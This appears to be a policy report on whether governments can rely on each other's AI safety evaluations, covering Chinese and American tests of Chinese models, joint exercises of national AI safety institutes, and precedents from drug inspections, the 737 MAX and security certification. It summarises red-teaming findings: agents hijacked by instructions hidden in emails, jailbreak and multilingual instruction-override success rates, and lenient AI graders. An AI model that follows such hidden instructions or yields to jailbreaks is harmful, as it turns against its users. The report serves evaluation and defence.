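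In February 2026 the China Academy of Information Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that also tests models, expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But according to AI Safety in China, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT has also usually published its results without naming the models, so the results are almost useless to a foreign government deciding which model to worry about. CAICT had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. It also tested coding models, and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking (AI Safety in China).

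Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, runs its own tests of American and Chinese models, though not on behalf of the government. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced its monitoring platform in 2025. The platform compares models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, which are much the same dangers AISI tests for.

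China's main AI standards committee also set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. At the group's first meeting, its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for anticipating frontier risks and suggested exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results. Such recognition is hard to imagine for tests of socialist core values, but much easier to imagine for tests of frontier risks.

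### CAISI's results on Chinese models

CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last jointly with AISI. In the first, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

Later Chinese models did better, but the gap remained. In CAISI's tests, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, although Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests, since CAISI included some that were not public and DeepSeek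 reported results from others. CAISI's estimate is more persuasive because it had committed to its list of tests in advance.

CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow the instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. But nine months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The model was less resistant than closed American models to attacks that CAISI developed for the test.

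With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten CAISI tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

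Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, didn't refuse to build attacks either. UK AISI and CAISI found it was well short of the best American models. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never got as far as running code of its choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20. K3 did complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts.

For political content, CAISI asks sensitive questions and counts how many Chinese Communist Party talking points the answers agree with. It announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates for DeepSeek V3.1 were only 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about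 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, but CAISI had expanded the question set by then, so these figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones.

### How far to trust the American figures

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A foreign official could reasonably wonder whether CAISI was free to find anything else. The later reports are reassuring because they include results favorable to Chinese models. For instance, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack.

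Some of the benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't repeat them. The blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, made this complaint about the DeepSeek report, and it is a fair one. CAISI doesn't seem to have replied directly, but it explains in later reports that private tests avoid the problem of models having already seen the answers. It also checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' own scores on public tests.

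For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI compared safeguards under unequal conditions. It tested American models as the public gets them, with the developers' extra filters switched on, and the Chinese models with no added filters. This is the right comparison for an American company that wants to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It doesn't describe what users of Z.ai's own service would get, and CAISI acknowledges that testing there might give different results.

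The biology result has a bigger weakness, because CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the detail was correct. A model that made up a protocol could therefore look as dangerous as one that gave a real protocol.

CAISI's choice of what to publish is also a problem. Officials told it in June to pause its public reports on models, but it published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. The pause evidently had exceptions, and both were for Chinese models. A partner that relied on CAISI's publications would learn a good deal about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but would learn about American models mainly from the comparison columns in those reports.

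Chinese criticism has focused more on motives than on methods. In September, the Chinese website Huxiu published a translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Chinese introduction dismissed the alleged threats as material for lobbying the US government to suppress China. It was responding to the think tank, not CAISI, and did not dispute any particular measurement.

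### Which results could carry across

The two governments could mark the same answer in opposite ways. If a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, a model that describes the army killing protesters would probably fail the Chinese test for harming the national image, while CAISI would count a denial of the killings as repeating a party narrative.

This doesn't make the two marking schemes equally accurate. The killings happened, so an ally such as Britain could well use a finding that a model denies them. Answers about territorial disputes are harder to mark. CAISI's test also covers only Beijing's narratives, and a French official worried about foreign influence might want to know how often American models repeat Washington's.

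No other state could usefully run China's content test on its behalf. Singapore's testers could put the questions to a model, but China would still have to write the questions, keep them up to date and judge every borderline answer. China would also not accept an American score that treats agreement with the Communist Party as a defect.

Tests of how much a model helps with a pathogen are less political, because instructions for growing a virus either work or they don't. Competent virologists in China and the United States should agree on whether they work, even if they disagree about 1989. The think-tank report on Huxiu includes roughly this kind of result, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. A Chinese official could find that score useful even while rejecting all of the report's recommendations. On hacking, CAICT's finding about coding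 models already broadly agrees with CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

One rough way to sort tests is by whether two competent testers who disagree about politics would mark the same answer the same way. They would agree on whether an exploit works or a virus is viable, but often not on whether an answer insults national heroes. Discrimination, privacy and the fundamental rights on the EU's wider list of risks fall somewhere in between. Countries can measure biological risk the same way even though each still chooses how much of it to accept.

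Politics can still affect a technical test through the choice of questions. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A Chinese tester would have little reason to include such prompts, and could honestly report that the code was fine.

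The same article proposes American standards for trustworthy models that would measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" alongside jailbreaks and hijacking. The US government may have good reasons to want that information, but if a model's safety rating depended on it, other governments would have the same trouble with the American rating that they have with a Chinese pass. Reporting the political score separately would be better, because a partner could then ignore it and use the rest.

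Secrecy would limit any exchange between China and the United States, even on biology, because neither government is likely to send the other its most dangerous test questions. They could more easily compare methods, agree on harmless substitute questions and exchange scores for models that both can test. The AI dialogue they began in May 2026 would be an obvious place to try this with one model.

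### What downloadable weights change

CAISI didn't need Z.ai's cooperation to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, and any government with enough computing power can do the same. Nobody can keep GLM-5.2 from AISI the way the White House could keep Mythos 5.1 from it. A government with the computing power to test an open-weight model can therefore choose whether to rely on a partner's results.

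Using AISI's finding on GLM-5.2 would also be fairly safe for Canada, because Canadian testers could download the same weights and repeat part of the work if they later doubted the finding. They would need to know the exact set-up, though. CAISI ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to offer that version itself, and scores on the mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

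Open weights also make tests of safeguards less important, because users can remove the safeguards. CAISI calls its own safeguards results a lower bound for this reason. Retesting a model's filters in French is much less useful when attackers can remove the filters instead of having to get past them. Tests of what the model can do still matter, and their results are the ones a government can best reuse from another country.

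AISI and CAISI nevertheless both tested GLM-5.2 this summer. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on The Last Ones, AISI's longer hacking test, the model got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. CAISI used shorter hacking tasks and placed it level with Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The results are compatible, and having both was useful because they suggest that the model is weaker at long operations than at single tasks. A third government that repeated either test would learn much less.

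Relying on a partner can also be faster, which matters because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The former State Department official says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed in the Commerce Department for months. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out a week after the model did. A small institute that insisted on its own test would probably have finished much later.

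The best reason for a government to test Chinese models itself is that they may have hidden behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that these models are already widely used across the American economy, that much of this use is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. If so, it helps to have several teams test them in different ways.

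These tests depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October Concordia AI reported new Chinese export controls on AI, though it did not expect them to end open-weight releases. If the releases did stop, foreign testers would need a Chinese company's permission, and perhaps the Chinese government's, to test its models properly.

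## Joint tests by the network of national institutes

A government that relies on a partner's test assumes that it would have got roughly the same result itself. National institutes have checked that assumption only a few times, mostly on older models that anyone can download. Their results nearly matched on a simple maths test once they had shared their code. Getting similar results was much harder when someone had to judge a model's answers, especially in a language other than English.

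### The American and British tests of late 2024

In autumn 2024, CAISI and AISI got early access to an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then to OpenAI's o1. They published joint reports under their names at the time.

US AISI and UK AISI's report on Claude (2024) covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The institutes discussed methods and how to interpret the results, but each ran its own tests. They called the tests "separate but complementary", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

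In biology, only CAISI published its findings. It gave the model multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark on practical laboratory research. Without outside tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI withheld its biology results, so a third government could not tell whether they agreed with CAISI's.

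The hacking tests of o1 are easier to compare. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that CAISI used the 40 public hacking tasks in Cybench. Given ten attempts at each task, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model 35%. AISI used 47 tasks, of which 32 were private. On the tasks it rated as suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best earlier model 90%. At the next difficulty level, both solved 46%.

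An official who saw only the American figures would have thought o1 was a clear advance in hacking. Judging by the British figures, it was no better than existing models, and perhaps slightly worse. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because ten percentage points on Cybench is only four tasks. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools, and the institutes had to adapt their software to help it. Their error margins did not include the effect of such choices.

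Neither institute ran the other's tasks, so the tests could not show whether CAISI would have reproduced AISI's scores. Dividing the work was a reasonable way to test more during a short period of access, but it provided almost no evidence on whether one government's result can replace another's.

The two institutes have continued to work together. OpenAI describes joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse, and the institutes' July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 included detailed scores. But the Network's first exercise is still the best evidence for a direct comparison of two institutes' scores on the same test.

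### Three scores on one maths test

In October and November 2024, CAISI, AISI and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes this as a pilot. The members knew that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, but wanted to study the testing process.

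One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason in writing before it answered. CAISI and Singapore used the same examples. The model scored 96.4% in CAISI's test, 94.8% in AISI's and 89.9% in Singapore's.

To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The cause was a combination of two settings: how much text the model could write, and how the software picked the final answer out of that text. A model that reaches the length limit before it finishes reasoning never gives an answer. If it finishes but writes the answer in an unexpected form, the software may miss it. Either way, the test records a failure on a problem the model can solve.

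Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the institutes fixed a problem with the set-up. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the set-up had caused more than 60% of the errors Singapore first recorded.

In a hacking test, the same fault would make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Singapore might not have noticed the problem on its own, because 89.9% is a plausible score. This is a good reason to have a partner check a result, but the partner could do so with little work, by reading the logs and rerunning a small sample. After the correction, all three scores were within 1.6 percentage points of one another, which is close enough for almost any decision a government might base on them.

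The institutes' scores differed on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Out of 100, AISI got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and CAISI 82.7. CAISI had let the model reason before answering and had put more work into its instructions, while the others had used basic ones. Debugging can't remove this gap, because it came from how much effort each institute chose to make, not from mistakes.

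A government that wants to know what a determined attacker could do should prefer the highest of these scores, whoever produced it, as long as the test was sound. AISI would have learned more about the model's ability from CAISI's score than from its own.

### The same questions in ten languages

CAISI also tested Llama in 14 languages during the pilot. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, focused on languages.

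*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, and attempts to override the models' instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages (Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu), and native speakers at the participating institutes marked the answers.

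On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Overall, the models did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but the gap was much larger for attempts to override instructions. In Japan's analysis, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. South Korea's institute found 98 cases where an attack worked only in Korean and 29 where it worked only in English.

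These results matter outside Japan and South Korea too. Anyone with a translation tool can attack a model in Japanese, so a weakness that Japanese testers find is also a weakness in the model that Britain uses.

#### Who marks the answers

An AI model also marked every answer, and it was often too lenient. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones.

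One Japanese result shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Human markers rejected 81 of 400 answers from one model (about 20%), while the AI judge rejected only 41 (about 10%), all of which the humans had also rejected. Across the exercise, humans and the AI judge disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the AI judge often accepted because of the warning.

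A partner that received only the lower figure would have badly underestimated the problem. But the human markers weren't fully reliable either. Only one person marked the Telugu answers. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes one of them changed their mind on a second reading.

#### What translation changes

The Malay version of one prompt used a word for "copy" where the English had "forge", which made a request to fake someone's handwriting fairly innocent. The AI judge was also inconsistent when names changed. It accepted an English story about a man called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version whose hero had an Afghan name.

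The law also differs between countries. Canada's institute pointed out that a prompt asking for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright protection in Canada, where the copyright on his work expired at the start of 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. Testers in the two countries can therefore correctly judge the same answer differently.

Some answers counted as harmless because nobody could understand them, and others were in the wrong language. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and another did so for half of the Cantonese prompts. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well have much smaller gaps between languages, so an old result in a minor language is a poor guide to a new model.

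Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems, with the same settings as Singapore. This part of the exercise most directly tested whether one institute could rely on another's results. Vij and colleagues do not appear to compare these runs with Singapore's, so it is hard to know how closely they matched.

The Paris exercise also covered hacking. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) explains that AISI tested Mistral Large on Cybench and on an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. This time the members agreed on software and prompts in advance, which made the results quicker to review. France also showed that an institute can sometimes let a partner run its internal tests.

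### Fraud, leaks and hacking by AI agents

The Network's third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on hacking, led by AISI.

To test for fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. The tools were simulated, so no agent could actually steal money. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in material the agent would read, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly.

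One agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. The two AI judges disagreed with human markers on 15% to 41% of the tasks. In one case, both judges treated a request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless.

These pass rates are hard for a partner to use because an agent could fail by doing something harmful, by refusing an innocent task, or by not working out how to do it. Both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that this was because they were worse at following those instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in that language as they became more capable. A government that saw only the score could have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

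Even the English baseline varied between the institutes' accounts of the same exercise. Canada's institute reported an overall English pass rate of 57.1% for the better agent, while France's reported 60%. The difference is small, and may have arisen because the two institutes handled unscorable tasks differently.

#### Hacking tests in three institutes

AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open-weight models, using Cybench and InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. The three first ran the same baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent, then varied one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's part.

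Many of the settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. In the main statistical analysis, changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect on success, and doubling the amount of text the models could process produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. One model was also sensitive to "temperature", which controls how random its output is. Its average score on InterCode fell by about 39% when the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15.

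This is fairly encouraging for governments that want to rely on each other's results, because small differences in set-up need not ruin a comparison. The evidence would be stronger if the report showed how closely the three institutes' baseline scores agreed, but it does not seem to. The two models were also weak by current standards. For a stronger model, a limit on text or attempts could easily determine whether it completes a long attack.

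A partner institute would also need the detailed results, because relying only on the summary would have led it to adjust the wrong model. In the detailed results, higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance and hardly affected Model F's, but the key findings in the summary at the end have the two models the other way round.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the test itself is wrong. One InterCode task told the models to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and 4 out of 10 attempts failed because of it. Three institutes could run that task, get the same score and all be wrong. The institutes found the error by reading what the models had done, which one careful institute could have done alone.

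The United States is not among the participants named in this exercise, although it attended the Network's meeting that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had prepared, so American work contributed to the largest joint test. The exercise does not show whether CAISI would have got the same results.

The Network does not appear to have published another joint exercise in 2026. It did not test an unreleased model in any of its three exercises, and in the last two it did not reveal which model got which score. This was sensible for studying methods and probably made cooperation easier, but it also meant that no government could use the scores to decide what to do about a particular model.

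### What smaller states need, and what they can afford

The joint exercises show what the smaller institutes care about. Singapore led the work on local languages, fraud and data leaks. According to UK AISI, it also published advice in 2026 on testing complete AI systems in realistic conditions. Japan supplied AnswerCarefully, a set of sensitive questions, along with its translations. South Korea looked at whether answers reflected Korean law and culture. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, some involving M-Pesa, a mobile payment service that many Kenyans use every day but that an American tester worried about biological weapons would be unlikely to think of.

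South Korea, Japan and Singapore differ in how they regulate AI, but none seems to require its government to repeat a partner's test. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires companies whose AI exceeds a computing threshold to assess and reduce its risks and report the results to the science ministry. As in the EU, the duty to assess falls on the company. The ministry could presumably compare a company's report with British test results if it had them. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties and relies mainly on cooperation. Singapore has no general AI law, and its institute is based at a university.

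Money is a bigger constraint. Canada's institute started with C$50 million over five years, which per year is roughly a tenth of what AISI spends. An institute of that size can pay for language experts and a few good engineers, but it would struggle to build a cyber range like AISI's Zero Energy. It also has less than AISI to offer OpenAI or Anthropic in return for early access.

The smaller institutes already divide the work with others. In the language exercise, Kenya, Canada, France and South Korea marked answers that Singapore had generated, so they did not have to run the models themselves. In the agent exercise, Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse hacking tests that AISI, the AI Office and Australia had run. They relied on a partner for the computing and technical set-up but made their own judgments.

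That division makes sense because a Kiswahili speaker can spot a bad translation that a well-funded institute in London would miss, and an institute in Nairobi doesn't need its own copy of every hacking test. But these exercises were research, and no participant used a partner's result to make a decision about a model, so the institutes were not yet fully relying on each other's results.

Outside the exercises, many countries depend on British and American testing without having agreed to. Kenya, for example, has no right to see AISI's results, and nobody has to tell Kenya if the testing stops, as some of it did during the American hold in September 2026.

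A formal arrangement could be better for both sides. A smaller state would receive detailed results on hacking and biology, and in return it could report weaknesses in languages its partner cannot test. Japan's finding on attempts to override instructions would have justified such an exchange.

### The Network's guidance of 2026

According to the UK government, the Network has concentrated since December 2025 on agreeing how to measure AI, with Britain as its coordinator. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST announced in the United States in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The Network released its first best-practice guidance around the time of the Seoul meeting in July.

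The document, published under the Network's initials as NAAIMES (2026), describes the steps of a test in order, starting with deciding what to find out. It builds on earlier guidance from NIST. Much of it covers problems the joint tests exposed, such as settings that change a model's output, different scoring criteria and poor records. Singapore and CAISI might have noticed the problem with the maths test before comparing scores if both had followed the document in 2024.

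The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. That makes it useful to the auditors that American companies have promised to hire, but it does not commit any government to accept another's results. It covers only automated tests, not trials with human novices. In automated tests, software, often another AI model, scores each answer without a person judging it directly, and the Japanese results show why a government might hesitate to accept such a score.

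Mutual recognition would also require governments to agree on who checks that an institute is competent, how far apart two scores can be before someone investigates, and which records must come with a result. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, argues that evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand, trust and use their results responsibly. The principle is sensible, but an institute deciding whether to cancel its own test needs a definite list of records. Based on the pilot, the list should include the code, the exact model version and the output logs, with a secure way to inspect any that are too dangerous to send.

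Agents are the most urgent gap in the joint tests. UK AISI notes that the members plan to work on them next. Agents are now the most worrying form of AI model for anyone defending a computer network. They also give testers far more choices than a maths test does, including which tools to provide, how long to let the agent run and what counts as success.

The Network could learn more about recognition without waiting for new guidance. Each institute could run the same small set of agent tasks on the same downloadable model, then publish its score beside the others and name the model. The Network could also publish the Japanese and Australian runs from the language exercise, which it should already have, next to Singapore's.

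## Medicines, aircraft and security products: when states accept each other's findings

Until 2017, American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same medicine factory in the same year, even if it had a good record. Now they usually read each other's reports instead. Aviation regulators and the agencies that certify secure hardware and software also accept foreign findings, although two air crashes showed that this can be dangerous. Governments in these fields faced much the same objections that they now raise about AI tests: the law makes them responsible, some of the evidence is confidential, and a foreign tester may miss something that matters at home.

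### Medicines: auditing 28 inspectorates

Inspections of medicine factories check good manufacturing practice, for instance whether a factory uses sound raw materials, follows its own procedures and runs a reliable testing laboratory. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections, but they never fully implemented the deal, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

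In July 2012, Congress allowed the US health secretary to recognise a foreign government's inspections, under a provision that appears in the U.S. Code as *Recognition of foreign government inspections*. The secretary must first find that government capable of meeting American requirements, and must carry out any audits needed to establish this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then use the foreign inspection results as evidence that a factory complies with American law, but it remains responsible for protecting patients.

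The same 2012 act dealt with trade secrets. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) explains that the agency may share certain confidential information about factories with a foreign government without the company's written consent. FDA must first certify that the government can protect the information and get its written promise to do so.

Checking the Europeans took much longer. Each EU country has its own inspectorate and some freedom in how it applies EU rules, so the FDA assessed all 28 separately. From 2014 it sent experts to watch EU officials audit the inspectorates, as the FDA official Abdoo (2019) describes in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*. The audits included factory inspections and used 78 indicators, drawn mainly from a cooperation scheme of more than 50 regulators. The FDA then read sample inspection reports, training records and conflict-of-interest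 policies to make its own assessment. The EU also assessed the FDA and finished in the summer of 2017.

Recognition began on 1 November 2017, once the FDA had approved eight inspectorates, the agreed minimum. Germany waited until 26 June 2019, and Slovakia, the last, until 11 July. Veterinary medicines followed from 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the authorities responsible for them in May 2026. Human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma are still outside the agreement, although the two sides had promised to consider them by July 2022.

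Full recognition for ordinary human medicines came 21 years after the first signature. The second attempt may have gone better partly because the FDA had watched European audits for three years before it had to accept any reports.

#### What each side kept

Under the current agreement, which the US Trade Representative publishes as *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*, to accept a report is to "rely on the factual findings" in it. If French inspectors report that a factory near Lyon ignored failed sterility tests, the FDA can treat that as established and still choose its own response. The responses available to each side also differ. A European statement of non-compliance stops companies from marketing the factory's products in the EU, while an FDA warning letter is only advisory.

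Each side also decides for itself whether to approve a drug. The FDA still does its own inspections before approval, because it has to check matters specific to each application, such as whether the company's data are authentic. It uses European reports to help decide whether such an inspection is necessary. In 2022 Congress extended the 2012 provision to pre-approval inspections, but the FDA wants both sides to study each other's programmes before it relies on European inspections of this kind. The Europeans have gone a little further. According to EMA, since October 2025 they have been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States and postpone their own while they assess an application.

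Either side can still carry out its own inspections, but under the agreement these are exceptions. It must give written notice, and the local inspectors may join the visit. A regulator can also reject a particular report, for example because it is inconsistent or defective medicine has turned up in pharmacies, but it must give its reasons. It can suspend recognition of a whole inspectorate in the same way. Requiring reasons covers one of the four questions for judging an objection, since the regulator's partner then knows what to fix.

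#### How many inspections it saved

By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading information from its partners. That year it cut its routine inspections there by 25%, according to ECA Academy's *MRA*. In fiscal 2025 it recognised 368 routine inspections of factories in the EU and 24 in Britain, according to FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*.

The FDA probably avoided fewer inspections than it recognised, because it would not have visited every one of those factories itself. The agency also made 199 routine inspections in the EU that year, but this figure includes medical device factories, which the agreement does not cover.

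The FDA made 28 inspections in the EU in response to a complaint or suspicion, again including devices, and recognised no inspections of this kind by foreign regulators there. It seems to rely on partners for routine checks and to inspect sites itself when it suspects a problem.

There is much less evidence on whether the arrangement made medicines safer. The FDA says it moved the inspectors this freed up to riskier factories, which is plausible. But a US National Academies committee that studied such agreements worldwide found surprisingly little data on how well they worked, as Abdoo acknowledges.

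### Aircraft: what European regulators missed on the 737 MAX

When Boeing designs an airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, and foreign regulators decide how much of that work to check. The *Technical Implementation Procedures* of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out three main routes. EASA can accept an American approval as it stands, issue its own approval without a technical review, or examine selected parts of the design.

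EASA examined selected parts of the 737 MAX under an earlier version of these procedures. It looked closely at the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays, and approved the aircraft in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. It gave less attention to MCAS, the flight-control software. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out to the agency that MCAS was new or critical.

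MCAS pushed the nose down in certain conditions so that the aircraft met the handling rules near a stall. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

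EASA relied on the FAA for much of the certification and then for the response to the first crash, and the FAA's work was inadequate both times. The FAA had left much of the certification to Boeing's employees, so EASA was partly relying on the manufacturer.

#### The European review

After the second crash, EASA spent more than 20 months on its own review. It audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight-control computer, made its own test flights and had its pilots try out failures in a simulator. Some of the results differed from those in Boeing's documents. The review covered the whole flight-control system and found that damage to one bundle of wires could move the stabiliser on the tail without a command from the pilots, a risk the original certification should have caught.

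The FAA (2020) completed its review on 18 November 2020, and EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021. Both required new software, changes to the wiring and more pilot training. EASA went further than the FAA in several ways:

- It let pilots pull a circuit breaker to stop the stick shaker, a device that rattles the controls to warn of a stall, if a faulty sensor had set it off.
- It banned certain high-precision approaches, because simulator tests had not fully shown that the aircraft could fly them accurately enough after a sensor failure.
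- It raised the minimum height for using the autopilot, because it assumed that pilots need a full second to notice a fault. The original approval had assumed half a second.
- It got Boeing to agree to further work, including a more reliable sensor system for the later 737-10 that Boeing would also fit to older MAX aircraft.

Other regulators also had longer-term concerns, but only EASA detailed what it expected and when, according to Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return*.

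In AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said of the flight tests and simulator sessions that the agency "did not rely on others to do this for us". This was nearly true, but EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. The agency disclosed this in a footnote and planned to finish the work later.

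It is hard to say how much the second review added. European and American airlines got the same software and wiring, and most of EASA's extra requirements concerned how pilots fly the aircraft. European pressure may also have shaped some changes that both regulators required. The sensor system is the clearest gain, because Congress wrote a similar requirement into American law in 2022. The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

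EASA still relies on American findings. Ky told the European Parliament that the EU's 2011 safety agreement with the United States had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in American projects, and that the agency would now be more independent. But FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* shows that the two regulators kept the agreement and revised their procedures in 2023. European approval of the 737-10 does not follow automatically from American approval. Boeing was still hoping to get European approval within "months", according to Ostrower's *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in “months”*.

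EASA's main mistake was in choosing what to examine, so it could have missed MCAS even if it had trusted every FAA test result. A government that relies on another government's AI test could make the same mistake. CAISI might measure a model's hacking ability accurately but fail to test the new ability that turns out to matter. Partners should therefore also ask each other what they did not test and why.

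### Security products: recognition at low levels

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory tests one version of a product against a list of security claims. A national body then checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Governments first agreed to recognise each other's certificates widely in 2000, and replaced that agreement in September 2014.

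The arrangement had 33 participants by December 2024, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some, including Jordan and Belgium, which had just joined, accept certificates but do not issue them. A country that cannot afford its own testing scheme can therefore still be a formal member, whereas Kenya, for example, has no comparable status for British AI tests.

Certificates can have one of seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly evaluators examined the product, not how secure it is. At level 2, evaluators test the product with limited information about its design. At level 4, they also look at some of the source code, and at level 7 the developer must supply mathematical proofs about the design.

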